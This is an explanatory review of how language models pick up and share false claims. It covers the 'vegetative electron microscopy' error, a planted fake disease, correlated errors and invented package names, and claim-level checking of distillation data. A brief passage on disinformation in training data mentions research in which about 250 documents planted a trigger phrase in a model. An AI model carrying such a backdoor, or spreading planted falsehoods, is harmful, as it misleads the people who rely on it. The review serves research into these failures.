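### "Vegetative electron microscopy"

The best-known web error that models have learned is "vegetative electron microscopy", a meaningless scientific term. Scientists use scanning electron microscopy to photograph very small objects, but there is no vegetative kind. *A weird phrase is plaguing scientific papers* (Snoswell, Witzenberger and El Masri, 2025) traced the term to two papers from the 1950s. The software that digitised them read straight across two columns of text and joined "vegetative" in one to "electron" in the other. Gizmodo, citing the website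 Retraction Watch, says one likely source is a 1959 paper on bacterial cell walls.

The term appeared again in two Iranian papers in 2017 and 2019, probably because of a translation error, since the Farsi words for "vegetative" and "scanning" differ by a single dot. By April 2025, Google Scholar listed 22 papers containing the phrase. The publisher Elsevier first defended its use in one of these papers and later issued a correction.

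Snoswell and colleagues tested whether models had learned the term "vegetative electron microscopy" by giving them extracts from the original papers to continue. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, consistently wrote the term, but the older models GPT-2 and BERT did not. Witzenberger told Freethink that this roughly dates when models picked up the phrase. The researchers compared what is known about the models' training data and identified Common Crawl as the most likely source.

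GPT-3 did not search the web, so it must have learned the phrase in training. The comparison with older models is weaker evidence of when this happened, because GPT-3 was also about a hundred times as large as GPT-2, and larger models memorise more of their training text. The extracts also came from the papers with the scanning error, so GPT-3 may have been reproducing a badly scanned page, which would not show that it would describe the technique as real when asked about microscopes.

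The researchers found the error in later models too, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5. The term became more common in papers during the 2020s, and authors who used chatbots may have helped spread it. Translation from Farsi could also have produced some of the new cases. No language model made the original error, so this case is evidence about how models pick up and repeat a falsehood rather than how they invent one.

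The term is hard to remove from future training sets because a filter that deleted every page containing it would also delete the articles that explain why it is wrong.

### A made-up disease

Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, invented a disease to find out whether chatbots would repeat it. She called it bixonimania, and its supposed symptoms were sore eyes and pink eyelids from too much screen time. In early 2024, her team published two blog posts and two preprints about it, according to Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake*.

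The preprints contained obvious clues that they were fake. The lead author's name translates as "the Lying Loser", and his university and its city do not exist. One paper stated that it was entirely made up, and the acknowledgements included thanks to colleagues on the Starship Enterprise.

In April 2024, Microsoft's Copilot described bixonimania as "an intriguing and relatively rare condition", and Google's Gemini said that blue light caused it. ChatGPT told users whether their symptoms matched. Some of the prompts named the disease, while others described discoloured eyelids. In an interview for Scientific American's *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably*, Osmanovic Thunström said chatbots suggested the disease only after ruling out more common conditions. A peer-reviewed paper later cited one of the preprints and described bixonimania as an emerging condition.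 Osmanovic Thunström believes this made the disease seem more credible to the models.

She designed the experiment around Common Crawl, assuming that models would learn about the disease from their training data. But she notes that chatbots now also take in live information from the internet, which could explain the results without any training. The first answers appeared only weeks or months after the first posts, and developers usually need longer than that to collect data, train a model and release it. Copilot is also built around Bing, Microsoft's search engine. The early answers are therefore more likely to have come from a web search than from training.

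Other tests of planted claims have the same problem. The BBC journalist Thomas Germain got AI tools to repeat an invented claim about his skill at eating hot dogs, as he describes in Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*. The University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2025) reports an audit that tested four chatbots with 13 prompts about Kremlin-linked stories. The chatbots repeated disinformation in 5% of responses and referred to Kremlin-linked disinformation sites in 8%. A link to such a site suggests that the chatbot found it by searching, but an answer without a link could have come from a search or from training.

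A developer can block a website from search results immediately, but this does not remove a claim that a model has already learned in training. The model may still repeat the claim in text that later models learn from.

### How to tell training from search

The simplest precaution is to test a model that can't search the web. DFRLab used Llama 3.1 405B Base, a Meta model that had not been trained as a chatbot and whose training data ended in December 2023. When the researchers gave it the opening sentence of a January 2023 article from the Russian state broadcaster RT, the model completed the article almost word for word. The article made false claims about US biological laboratories in Ukraine, and Common Crawl had archived it at least 17 times in 2023.

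A guess is not a plausible explanation for that result, so the text must have been in the model's training data. The test does not establish that the model treats the claims as true, because a model can recite an article and still describe its claims as false. Common Crawl had also archived nearly 10,000 pages from another Russian site, Reliable Russian News, but the model did not reproduce the articles that the researchers tried. Meta may have filtered them out, or they may have appeared too rarely in the training data for the model to memorise them.

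DFRLab cites research in which about 250 documents were enough to compromise a model, but the documents were used to plant a trigger phrase rather than a false claim.

A stronger test for bixonimania, or for any other published falsehood, would combine several comparisons:

- **Models from before and after publication.** They should be of similar size and come from the same developer, with web search switched off. Otherwise, a larger model's better memory could look like the effect of newer data.
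- **Published and unpublished inventions.** A model that explains a disease that nobody has ever written about may also be guessing about bixonimania.
- **Questions that don't reveal the answer.** Asking what causes pink eyelids in office workers is better than asking whether bixonimania is caused by screens.
- **Training sets with and without the false pages.** If a model repeats the claim only when its training set contained those pages, they are very likely the cause.

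The last comparison requires access to the training data and enough computing power to train a model twice, so it is practical mainly for small models with public training sets. Searching a large collection for suspect pages takes much less computation. In *The Digital Poisoners*, Brandizzi checked 29.1 billion Common Crawl documents for 306 Pravda-network domains in 1,482 hours of processor time, or about a day on a 64-core machine. But finding a page in the crawl doesn't establish that a particular developer used it. Researchers can usually only compare a closed model's answers with those of earlier versions.

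Publicity makes these tests harder over time. Bixonimania now has a Wikipedia page, and many articles explain that it was a hoax. A model trained on recent pages may call the disease fake even if an earlier version learned to diagnose it.

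## Surveys of shared wrong answers across models

Training a student on replies from several models can cancel out the models' errors only where those errors differ. If models from five companies all wrongly date Varnholt to 1874, the student learns that date. The agreement may also help trace the error's source, because the models could have learned it from the same web page or from one another's output.

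Error correlation is the degree to which two models are wrong on the same questions, beyond what chance would give, whether or not their wrong answers match. *HalluScore* (2026) reports a 70% overlap between the questions on which two Qwen models hallucinated, but those questions may have been hard for both models, and their wrong answers may have differed. Identical wrong answers are a greater danger than different ones for a student trained on several teachers.

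### Choosing the same wrong option

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared models' answers to multiple-choice exam questions on two public leaderboards, Stanford's Helm and one run by Hugging Face. For each pair of models, they took the questions both got wrong and measured how often the two chose the same option. They then estimated how this rate varied with the models' characteristics.

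| | Helm | Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 71 | 349 |
| Questions | 14,042 | 12,032 |
| Same wrong answer when both were wrong | 60% | 42% |
| Expected if models picked wrong options at random | 33% | 13% |
| Effect of having the same developer | +2 points | +7 points |
| Effect of having the same architecture | no data | +8 points |
| Effect of both models being well above average in accuracy | +14 points | +5 points |

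"Well above average" here means one standard deviation above the mean. On Helm, accuracy mattered far more than whether two models had the same developer, so two accurate models from different companies would typically share more of their wrong answers than two average models from the same company.

Random picking is a low baseline, because exam writers try to make wrong options tempting. Suppose one wrong option on every Helm question attracted 75% of the wrong answers and the other two attracted 12.5% each. Two models that chose independently in these proportions would agree on 0.75² + 2 × 0.125² = 59% of the questions they both got wrong. Tempting options could therefore account for nearly all of the average agreement on Helm, even if the models' errors had no common source.

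These factors can't explain the most extreme pair, Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X v3. Both models were wrong on about 22% of the Helm questions, or roughly 3,100, and they gave different wrong answers on only about four of them. Kim and colleagues know of no publicly stated link between the two. Student models usually correct some of their teachers' errors and add others, so agreement this close looks more like one model under two names, or a mistake in the leaderboard's records, than ordinary distillation.

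*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* also found that mistakes become more similar as models become more capable. Accurate models agree often simply because both are right, so the researchers adjusted for this:

similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) ÷ (1 − expected agreement).

Expected agreement is how often two independent models with the same accuracies would agree. If each is right 80% of the time on questions with four options, they would agree on 0.8² + 0.2²/3 ≈ 65% of the questions. If they actually agree on 75%, their similarity is about 0.28. The full measure uses the probabilities the models give every option, so it counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement.

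This measure helped predict how much strong students gained from a weak teacher's labels. They gained more on tasks where they were less similar to the teacher before training.

### Two models and one false claim

A high correlation doesn't by itself reveal how many false claims two models share, because that also depends on how often each is wrong. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the relationship for models that judge whether claims are true. If p₁ and p₂ are the shares of false claims that the two models accept, and r is the correlation between their errors, then

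both accept = p₁p₂ + r × √[p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)].

The first term is the overlap that independent errors would produce, and the second is the extra overlap from correlation. Suppose one model accepts 10% of false claims and the other 5%. With independent errors, both accept 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.5% of them. If r is 0.3, the second term adds 0.3 × √(0.09 × 0.0475), or about 2 percentage points, for a total of about 2.5%. The first model then accepts about half of the false claims that the second accepts, instead of a tenth. The overlap can't exceed the second model's 5% error rate, which it reaches when r is about 0.69.

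Gorbett and colleagues tested whether choosing models from different families reduces this overlap. They used 15 open models with 1.7 to 405 billion parameters and five collections of true and false claims. For the main comparison, they used two kinds of probe to read each model's true-or-false judgment from its internal activity.

| Probe | Correlation, same family | Correlation, different families | Both accept, same family | Both accept, different families |
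|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mass-mean | 0.36 | 0.26 | 9.8% | 8.9% |
| Logistic | 0.42 | 0.35 | 8.4% | 8.9% |

Pairs of models from different families had less correlated errors than pairs from the same family, but accepted nearly as many of the same false claims. This is partly because two of the five families contained only one model each, and those models were less accurate than average. Leaving them out removed the difference in accuracy, but shared errors were still only about one point lower across families with the first probe and no lower with the second. The rate of shared errors varied far more between individual pairs, from 0.5% to 29%.

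The formula explains why diversity helped so little. Suppose two models each accept 20% of false claims and the correlation r between their errors is 0.3, so both accept the same 8.8% of false claims. Halving the correlation lowers this shared error rate to 6.4%, while halving both models' error rates lowers it to 3.7%. At these levels, a developer choosing several teachers, or a second model to check the first one's text, would usually gain more from choosing more accurate models than from choosing models made by different companies.

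Adding more teachers also helps only up to a limit. The earlier formula for the number of independent answers equivalent to k correlated ones, k/(1 + (k − 1)r), never exceeds 1/r. Any number of teachers is therefore equivalent to fewer than three independent ones when r is 0.36, and fewer than four when r is 0.26. The formula is exact only for averages of equally noisy numbers, so it's a rough guide to votes among models.

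In their written verdicts on whether each claim was true, both models in a pair accepted 30.2% of the false claims. Much of this overlap came from a shared tendency to answer yes rather than from shared false beliefs. When Gorbett and colleagues set a stricter threshold, so that the models said yes only as often as the mass-mean probes did, the figure fell to 13.3%.

### Fifteen models on Colombian law

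Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, tested 15 models without internet access on 305 four-option multiple-choice questions. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote among all 15 was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 90.5%.

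The vote removed more than a third of the errors made by the average model, which scored about 74.6%, so Manrique and colleagues' conclusion that voting doesn't help is too strong. The vote did worse than Gemini because it gave the weakest models, which scored below 60%, the same weight as the strongest. Correlated errors still greatly reduced the vote's accuracy. Fifteen models of average accuracy with independent errors would have produced a correct majority more than 98% of the time.

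At least one model chose the right answer on 98.4% of the questions. Fifteen models picking at random from four options would include the right one 1 − 0.75¹⁵ = 98.7% of the time, so the figure doesn't support Manrique and colleagues' conclusion that the models collectively know the answers.

The 87% isn't directly comparable with Kim and colleagues' 60% either. If the 87% is the average share of failing models that chose the most popular wrong option, chance alone would produce a figure well above a third. Two models picking at random among three wrong options would average 67% on that measure, and a question that only one model got wrong would always score 100%.

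The questions that nearly every model failed were often unusual. In two of the five that no model answered correctly, the right option was "both" or "none", and the models chose a more specific option instead. Another referred to a resolution missing from the prompt. One of the ten hardest questions had an option that read "thirty percent (10%)". A wrong answer to such a question is weak evidence of what a model has learned about Colombian law.

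### Letter habits and faulty answer keys

Models may also agree because they favour or avoid the same answer letter. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, Ding (2026) tested this with GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options. GPT-4.1 and its smaller version chose D only about 15% of the time, even after Ding shuffled the options. If two models both avoid D, they have fewer wrong options to choose from and are more likely to pick the same one.

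Ding then compared GPT-4.1 with three Claude models on 46 questions. To find out how often the models would agree just because they favor certain letters, Ding shuffled each model's wrong answers among the questions, keeping its number of As, Bs, Cs and Ds the same.

| Claude model | Questions both got wrong | Same wrong answer | Expected from letter habits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5 | 15 | 67% | 31% |
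| Sonnet 4.6 | 14 | 71% | 38% |
| Opus 4.7 | 12 | 50% | 27% |

The models agreed on wrong answers about twice as often as expected from their tendencies to pick certain answer letters, although the difference for Opus could be due to chance. The numbers are small, and the comparison doesn't rule out the possibility that the models agreed because some wrong options looked more plausible than others.

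GPT-4.1 also repeated the same wrong answers across tries. In 77% of the GPQA results, it gave the same answer in at least 40 of 50 tries, and 48% of those answers were incorrect. On questions this hard, it often behaves like the teacher in Case B, whose most probable answer is false.

In *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, Ali (2026) looked for groups of questions that models tend to get right or wrong together, which might indicate a shared gap in knowledge. Twenty-four models from ten families answered 500 exam questions four times, with the options in a different position each time. After allowing for the models' overall skill, Ali found that the strongest remaining pattern followed the letter of the correct answer, not the question. It came mostly from one small model, Llama 3.2 1B, which chose A in 81% of its replies to the original version and so seemed to know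 the questions whose answer was A.

Ali next counted an answer as correct only if the model got it right in all four positions. The remaining effect was barely statistically significant, and it disappeared when Ali kept only one model from each group of near-duplicates, such as Llama 3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B. This doesn't contradict Kim and colleagues' findings, because Ali recorded only whether an answer was right, not which wrong answer the model chose. The test would also miss many real gaps, since in simulations it detected a second skill half as strong as the first in only about a fifth of cases.

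A faulty answer key can also make two models appear to share an error when both gave the correct answer. In Ding's study, all four models were marked wrong on the same six of the 46 questions. On one of these, they all answered D, but the key said B. Ding considers some of the questions ambiguous or mislabelled.

Faulty answer keys could explain part of the tendency for accurate models to share more errors. For example, a test might have 1,000 questions, 20 of them with a wrong key. Two weak models both fail 300 of the sound questions and choose the same wrong option on 45% of those, while two strong models both fail 40 and also agree on 45%. If all four models answer the 20 faulty questions correctly, they are marked wrong for giving the same answer, so the weak pair appears to share 48% of its errors and the strong pair 63%. The strong pair's figure is higher because faulty questions make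 up a third of its apparent errors, a larger share than for the weak pair.

Faulty answer keys are unlikely to be the whole explanation. Gorbett and colleagues found a correlation of 0.28 for the models' written verdicts on a collection of simple, curated statements with almost no wrong labels, and 0.24 on the collection with the most doubtful labels.

### Inventions without a common source of options

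Open-ended answers avoid some of these problems, because the models don't choose from a list that someone else wrote. In *Shared Imagination*, an early study of shared inventions, Zhou, Xiong and colleagues (2024) combined open-ended and multiple-choice formats. They asked 13 models to make up a concept in physics, law or another subject, write a multiple-choice question about it as if it were real, and mark one of the four options as "correct". Other models then tried to answer, with the options in a new order.

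The answering models chose the intended answer 54% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing. When the model writing the question first wrote a paragraph about its concept, the figure rose to 86%, although the answering models never saw the paragraph. The researchers tried 340 of the questions themselves and did much worse than the models.

Clues in the questions partly explain the 86% success rate. For most of the models that wrote a paragraph first, the intended answer was the longest option more than half the time. Length alone could not explain so high a rate, but the result shows only that models can identify what other models present as a plausible answer, not that they would invent the same claim independently.

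Older models could not do this, including GPT-NeoX, which has 20 billion parameters and predates ChatGPT. Newer models with only 7 billion parameters could, even before any training to follow instructions. The newer models may have learned from web pages that ChatGPT wrote, but they are also better models, and the experiment can't separate these two explanations.

Software packages provide a stricter test, since a package name either exists in a public registry or doesn't. Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, gave five recent models from four companies nearly 40,000 programming requests each. Together the models invented 2,282 different package names, including 104 that all five had in common. Those 104 were under 5% of the names but, by Churilov's counts, about 42% of all mentions of nonexistent packages. A student model trained on code from all five would therefore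 see the shared names far more often than most of the others.

On average across pairs of models, 22% of the names that either model invented were invented by both. For DeepSeek V3.2 and GPT-5.4-mini, the figure was 34%, or 344 of 1,005 names. Churilov can't tell whether the overlap comes from shared training data or similar naming habits, and draws no conclusion about whether either model learned from the other.

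Many of the shared names are clearly based on real ones. More than half of the 104 differ from a registered package by a single character. Others extend a real naming convention. Four, for example, use the prefix of the Ember project, whose modules exist only inside its main package. Programming tutorials that call a package by an informal name could also lead several models to the same mistake.

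*When LLMs Invent Rust Crates* (Zheng, Guan and Liu, 2026) describes a similar source of error in the programming language Rust. External packages and internal modules can look alike in Rust code, so a model may treat a standard module as a separate package. Two models trained only on correct code could make this mistake independently.

Checking errors can also inflate the count of shared invented names. Earlier versions of Churilov's study reported 127 names common to all five models. Checks against the live registries reduced the number to 104, and 26 of the names removed had come from correct code that used a real package whose module has a different name.

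Models agree on falsehoods much less often when they cite academic papers. Naser (2026), in *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, collected 69,557 references from ten models and searched for them in three databases. Of the titles given by only one model, 16.5% matched a real work, compared with 87.4% of those given by two models and 95.6% of those given by three or more. Models usually invented different titles, but several could name the same well-known paper.

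References probably differ from package names because they have more plausible wrong answers. A package name is short and often follows from the name of a real tool. A title has many words, and changing a few of them makes it a different title. Agreement between teachers is therefore good evidence that a reference exists but weaker evidence that a package does. A founding date would fall somewhere in between, with perhaps a hundred plausible years, some much more likely to be given than others.

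### From a shared error to a shared source

Several causes could make two models give the same false answer, and more than one may be at work. Each calls for a different test:

| Possible cause | A test |
|---|---|
| Both models read the same false web text | Train matched models with and without that text |
| One model learned from the other's output | Give one model arbitrary false facts and look for them in models trained on its text |
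| The wrong option is tempting | Ask the question without options |
| The answer key is wrong | Have experts check the questions that most models fail |
| Similar models generalise in similar ways | Train them on collections with no documents in common |

Tempting wrong options and faulty answer keys explain much of the agreement between models on exams, but they can't explain why five models produce the same nonexistent package name. The most likely causes of that are shared web text in their training data and similar generalisation. Models can also learn errors from one another, but this explanation has the least direct evidence. None of these surveys compared a model's errors before and after it was trained on another model's output.

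Models may pick up shared biases, as well as individual errors, from human writing. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini to forecast the answers to 568 yes-or-no questions. The average correlation between their errors was 0.77. Before ChatGPT's release, human forecasters had overestimated and underestimated the likelihood of the same kinds of events as the models, which suggests that the models learned these tendencies from people.

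Both results are weaker than they look. Spiro defines the error as the forecast minus the outcome (1 for yes, 0 for no), so sharing the same outcomes makes forecasters' errors correlate. Two forecasters who answered 50% to every question would have perfectly correlated errors without sharing any false belief. The comparison with people covers only five categories of question and falls just short of statistical significance.

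Planting arbitrary errors is the clearest way to tell whether models share a wrong answer because of a common source or because they reason similarly. Researchers could invent 20 towns, choose a founding year for each at random from the nineteenth century, and put the dates into one source only. If a model that had never seen the dates had a 1% chance of guessing each one, it would get three or more of the 20 right about once in a thousand attempts. Map publishers have used the same idea, adding streets that don't exist to catch copyists. The meaningless term "vegetative electron microscopy" served as an accidental marker, because no model was likely to arrive at it by reasoning.

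To distinguish web text from distillation, the researchers would put one set of towns on web pages and teach a second set only to one teacher model. A later model that gave dates from the second set must have learned them from the teacher's output, directly or through pages that reproduced it. A third, unreleased set would show how often models guess.

Topaz, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models*, came close to such a test by using false references that were already in print. They took 50 passages from published papers, each containing an invented reference, removed that reference, and asked 26 models without web search to supply the missing one. If the models had learned the printed inventions, they should have reproduced some of them, but they almost never did. The identifiers matched in 0.1% of cases, and the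 titles had an average similarity of 0.34 on a scale from 0 to 1.

The models still shared a habit of inventing references, though not a particular false claim. Over half of their responses were invented references. Even when they named a real paper and gave a working identifier, they listed the authors correctly only 52% of the time. When they got the list wrong, they usually kept the real first author and made up the others. This resembles induced guessing more than inherited error, although the study can't show where the habit came from.

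Topaz and colleagues' result doesn't rule out that models inherit invented references that appear more often. Many of the 50 invented references may have been in only one paper, and some of the models came out as early as March 2023, possibly before that paper. A test with planted dates would need to vary how many pages repeat each date, which would also show how many mentions it takes to teach a model an obscure false fact.

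## Trials of claim-by-claim checking of generated data

Models share so many errors that adding a second teacher often won't correct the first one's. A developer can also check the teacher's text before training a student on it. Suppose the teacher writes: "Varnholt is a charming market town. It dates from 1874, and its people held a centenary fair in 1974." The usual check has five steps:

1. A model splits the text into atomic claims: Varnholt is a market town, it dates from 1874, and its people held a centenary fair in 1974. It leaves out "charming", which is an opinion.
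2. The model rewrites each claim so that it makes sense alone. "It dates from 1874" becomes "The town of Varnholt dates from 1874".
3. A program looks for evidence about each claim.
4. A checker, usually another model, labels each claim as supported, contradicted or undecided. The town's charter contradicts 1874, but no document mentions a fair, so that claim is undecided.
5. The developer deletes the false date, corrects it, hedges it or drops the whole document.

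If the developer corrects only the date, the centenary fair stays in the text and still implies that the town dates from 1874.

The second step is particularly error-prone. In *JointCQ* (2025), only 61.8% of extracted claims made sense alone at the first attempt, although over 90% met each of the other criteria. *Stick to What You Know* (Becker, Kemmler and colleagues, 2026) gives the example "He has appeared in numerous films", which no checker can judge without knowing who "he" is. Splitting can also change a claim's meaning or remove context that the checker needs. *ElementCheck* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2026) therefore checks simple sentences whole and the parts of complicated ones separately.

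According to Wang and colleagues, FActScore, which Min and colleagues published in 2023, was the first system to check long texts one atomic claim at a time. It was designed for biographies and used Wikipedia as evidence. SAFE, which Wei and colleagues published in 2024, searches the web instead. Both systems score the accuracy of a model's answers, but the same steps can clean training text.

### Where the evidence comes from

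If the developer has a reliable document about the subject, the checker only has to compare two texts, which even a small model can do fairly well. *The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning* (2025) compared checkers with human judgements of claims from biographies. MiniCheck, which has 770 million parameters, was right 83.1% of the time, and GPT-4o 84.3%. If the document is accurate but incomplete, the checker will reject true claims that the document doesn't mention.

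Web search covers more subjects but costs more. In *VEX-Bench*, Huang, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that checking a false article with a model that searched the web cost 3 to 169 times as much as generating the article. Search results can also include pages that repeat the error.

A second model can judge claims from memory, without any documents, but it will tend to accept the misconceptions it shares with the teacher.

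The developer can also ask the teacher the same question several times and keep only the answers that recur. This catches random errors, but a false date that the teacher gives nearly every time will pass.

Checking is getting cheaper. *PremiseCheck* (2026) matched GPT-5.5's accuracy at about half the cost, though it was tested on comments from reviews of scientific papers, not on training data. *InFi-Check* (2026) trained small checkers that cost a third to a sixth as much as leading commercial models. They took 34 to 38 seconds to check a long claim against a long document, while the commercial models took about 50.

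Small checkers may do worse on real errors than on artificial ones. In *PrefixNLI*, Harary, Hirsch and colleagues (2025) trained a small checker to detect errors in unfinished sentences. Its F1 score, which combines the share of errors it found with the share of its warnings that were right, was 78 out of 100 on summaries that a model had deliberately altered, but 48 on errors that models had made by themselves. The first test had equal numbers of right and wrong examples, which may explain part of the difference.

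### What a filter leaves behind

Suppose a teacher's text contains one million claims, 8% of them false. A checker removes 80% of the false claims and wrongly removes 5% of the true ones.

| | False claims | True claims |
|---|---|---|
| Before checking | 80,000 | 920,000 |
| Removed | 64,000 | 46,000 |
| Remaining | 16,000 | 874,000 |

The share of false claims falls from 8% to about 1.8%, but 42% of the claims that the checker removed were true. In general,

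remaining false share = f(1 − d) ÷ [f(1 − d) + (1 − f)(1 − w)],

where f is the original false share, d is the share of false claims that the checker removes, and w is the share of true claims that it wrongly removes.

This imaginary checker judges about 94% of the claims correctly, which is much better than MiniCheck or GPT-4o did on biographies. A checker that was right on 83% of both true and false claims would also leave about 1.8% of the remaining claims false, but it would remove 156,000 true claims instead of 46,000.

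Checking is also less worthwhile when the teacher is more accurate. If only 1% of the claims were false, the original checker would remove 8,000 false claims and 49,500 true ones.

The errors that checking misses are likely to be the ones a student learns most easily. Suppose 60,000 of the 80,000 false claims are random slips and 20,000 are misconceptions that the checker tends to share. If it catches 95% of the slips but only 35% of the misconceptions, it removes 80% of the false claims. That leaves 3,000 slips and 13,000 misconceptions, so misconceptions rise from a quarter of the false claims to about four fifths. The text has far fewer errors, but those left are more consistent, so the student is less likely to average them out.

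The true claims that the checker removes are likely to be about obscure subjects, which fewer documents mention and a second model is less likely to know. If a quarter of the 920,000 true claims are about such subjects, and the checker wrongly removes 14% of these and 2% of the rest, the total is again 46,000, but 70% of the removed claims are about obscure subjects. Varnholt's real founding date could easily be among them.

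### Students trained on checked text

A cleaner training set is useful only if it makes the student more accurate, so the best evidence comes from comparing students trained on checked and unchecked text. In 2023, Tian and colleagues introduced factuality tuning, which trains a model to prefer the more accurate of its own answers. In 2024, Lin and colleagues introduced FLAME. When a training question asks for facts, FLAME replaces the human answer with one the student wrote before fine-tuning. The idea is that the student should write mostly what it already knows.

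*The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning* trained three 7-billion-parameter models on their own text. Each model wrote ten biographies of each of about 7,200 people. The researchers split these into claims, kept some of the claims and had another model join them into new biographies. One version kept claims that the person's Wikipedia page supported, another kept claims that a probe of the model's internal activity classified as true, and a third kept claims at random. For comparison, the researchers also trained the models on text from Wikipedia.

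The table shows the percentage of claims that Wikipedia supported when the models wrote about people who were not in the training set.

| Training text | Mistral | Gemma | Llama 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 29.6 | 25.5 | 31.6 |
| Wikipedia | 54.9 | 36.2 | 32.9 |
| Own claims, kept at random | 53.4 | 43.3 | 42.2 |
| Own claims, supported by Wikipedia | 69.5 | 57.8 | 60.5 |
| Own claims, accepted by the probe | 76.6 | 62.1 | 65.9 |

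Keeping claims at random helped because it taught the models to write less. Mistral's biographies shrank from 63 claims to about 12. All versions of the training data had the same number of claims per example, so the further gain of 15 to 18 points from checking claims against Wikipedia must have come from which claims the researchers kept.

The probe improved the students more than Wikipedia did, even though the text it selected was less accurate. It tended to select shorter, less detailed claims, and its advantage was generally greatest on rarer subjects. The researchers attribute this to unfamiliar facts in the training text, which they say encourage induced guessing. That would also explain why training on Wikipedia helped so little.

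The trial used MiniCheck to select the claims supported by Wikipedia, label the probe's training data, and score the final test. This is a weakness because a student that learned to write false claims that MiniCheck accepts would have scored higher.

Becker and colleagues compared several methods on a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 student model, using about 3,500 questions and human answers. In one, they checked the student's own answers against Wikipedia and deleted unsupported claims. In another, they started with the human answers and deleted claims the student didn't seem to know. For each claim, GPT-5 mini wrote five questions, and before fine-tuning, the student answered each one twice. They kept the claim if at least two questions produced a matching answer and no more than two produced a contradictory one.

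They then asked the trained students for biographies of 500 people. The numbers of unsupported claims below are approximate, calculated from the other figures.

| Training answers | Refusals | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Share supported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human answers | 4 | 5,061 | 9,000 | 36.0% |
| Student's own, unchecked (FLAME) | 6 | 5,066 | 9,800 | 34.0% |
| Student's own, checked against Wikipedia | 14 | 2,453 | 4,000 | 37.8% |
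| The same, starting from longer drafts | 6 | 3,663 | 5,000 | 42.3% |
| Human answers, only claims the student knew | 252 | 2,561 | 2,000 | 56.2% |

Checking the student's own answers against Wikipedia reduced unsupported claims by 59% and supported claims by 52%, so the student had mainly learned to write less. Starting from longer drafts preserved more of the supported claims.

The results were better on a second test, which covered 500 subjects from fields such as computing and geography. Checking the longer drafts cut unsupported claims by about a third compared with FLAME, with almost no loss of supported ones. A small model may know too little about obscure people for filtering to improve its biographies of them.

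The official score on the biographies overstates the last method's benefit because it counts every refusal as fully correct. The score rises from 34.1 with the human answers to 76.4 with the filtered ones. Without the 252 refusals, the filtered average is about 52. That is still a clear improvement, although the people the student agreed to write about were probably better known. This filter was applied to human answers, while the Wikipedia check was applied to the student's own answers, so comparing the two methods doesn't isolate the effect of the filter.

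Testing the student's knowledge on 64,301 claims cost only $43.98 in GPT-5 mini fees, or about $680 per million claims, not counting the computation for the student's own answers.

### Repairing answers and rejecting them whole

Lewis and colleagues corrected errors instead of deleting them. They trained Llama 3 8B on four versions of the same 534 answers to questions about a television manual, then measured how many of the model's claims the manual supported.

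| Training answers | Claims supported by the manual |
|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 90.8% |
| Uncorrected | 88.0% |
| Corrected by hand | 88.1% |
| Corrected by GPT-4o | 89.7% |
| Corrected by Llama 3, 70 billion parameters | 82.0% |

With only 50 test questions, most of these differences could be due to chance, and no correction method made the student significantly better than it was before fine-tuning. GPT-4o's corrections seem to have been no worse than a person's. The low score after Llama 3's corrections suggests that a poor checker can do more harm than leaving the text alone.

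Lee and Liang (2026), in *Self-Verified Distillation*, rejected whole answers. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model wrote eight solutions to each problem, then checked each one itself in three ways. It guessed the question from the solution and compared that guess with the real question, looked for errors of fact and logic, and judged whether the answer was correct. It ran each check five times, and a solution had to pass every time.

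Training on the solutions that passed raised the model's scores in two mathematics competitions by an average of 8.4 percentage points. Filtering with a single correctness check, also repeated five times, raised them by 4.9 points. The comparison tests all three checks together, so it doesn't show how much the factual check contributed. Training on unfiltered solutions made the model worse at programming, while training on filtered ones improved it. These tasks depend on reasoning, and a model can often find a mistake in a calculation by redoing it, but it can't check an arbitrary fact that way.

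In all these trials except part of the television study, the students learned from their own text or from human answers. *Rethinking LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) used a separate teacher, training a Llama 2 model on answers from Llama 3. Choosing answers by an automatic score generally worked better than choosing them at random, but the score measured overall quality, not the truth of individual claims. The evidence that claim-by-claim checking helps is therefore weaker for ordinary distillation than for models trained on their own text.

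### Undecided claims and unreliable sources

The evidence often neither supports nor contradicts a claim. *It's All Training* (2026) asked twelve models to describe 500 subjects and compared their claims with the matching Wikipedia articles. The articles left between 44% and 73% of the claims undecided, depending on the model. For Phi-4-mini, a Microsoft model, the articles supported 27% of the claims, contradicted 8% and left 65% undecided.

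A developer who kept only the supported claims would lose nearly three quarters of Phi-4-mini's text. Deleting only the contradicted claims would keep 92% of the text, but about 70% of what remained would be unverified. The stricter rule suits medical advice, where a false claim can do serious harm, but for local history it could remove most of the teacher's correct claims.

Hedging is a compromise, since the student can still learn the claim along with the doubt. *It's All Training* uses training text that includes reasoning with symbols for certainty and uncertainty. Wikipedia supported 50% of the largest student's claims when its reasoning contained mostly certain symbols, and 41% when it contained mostly uncertain ones. The symbols were therefore related to accuracy, but not closely enough to separate true claims from false ones.

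The evidence can also be wrong, for example if a search for Varnholt finds only pages that copied 1874 from a faulty guide. Becker and colleagues checked their training text against a 2023 copy of Wikipedia, which can't contain mistakes added later but also can't support true claims about later events.

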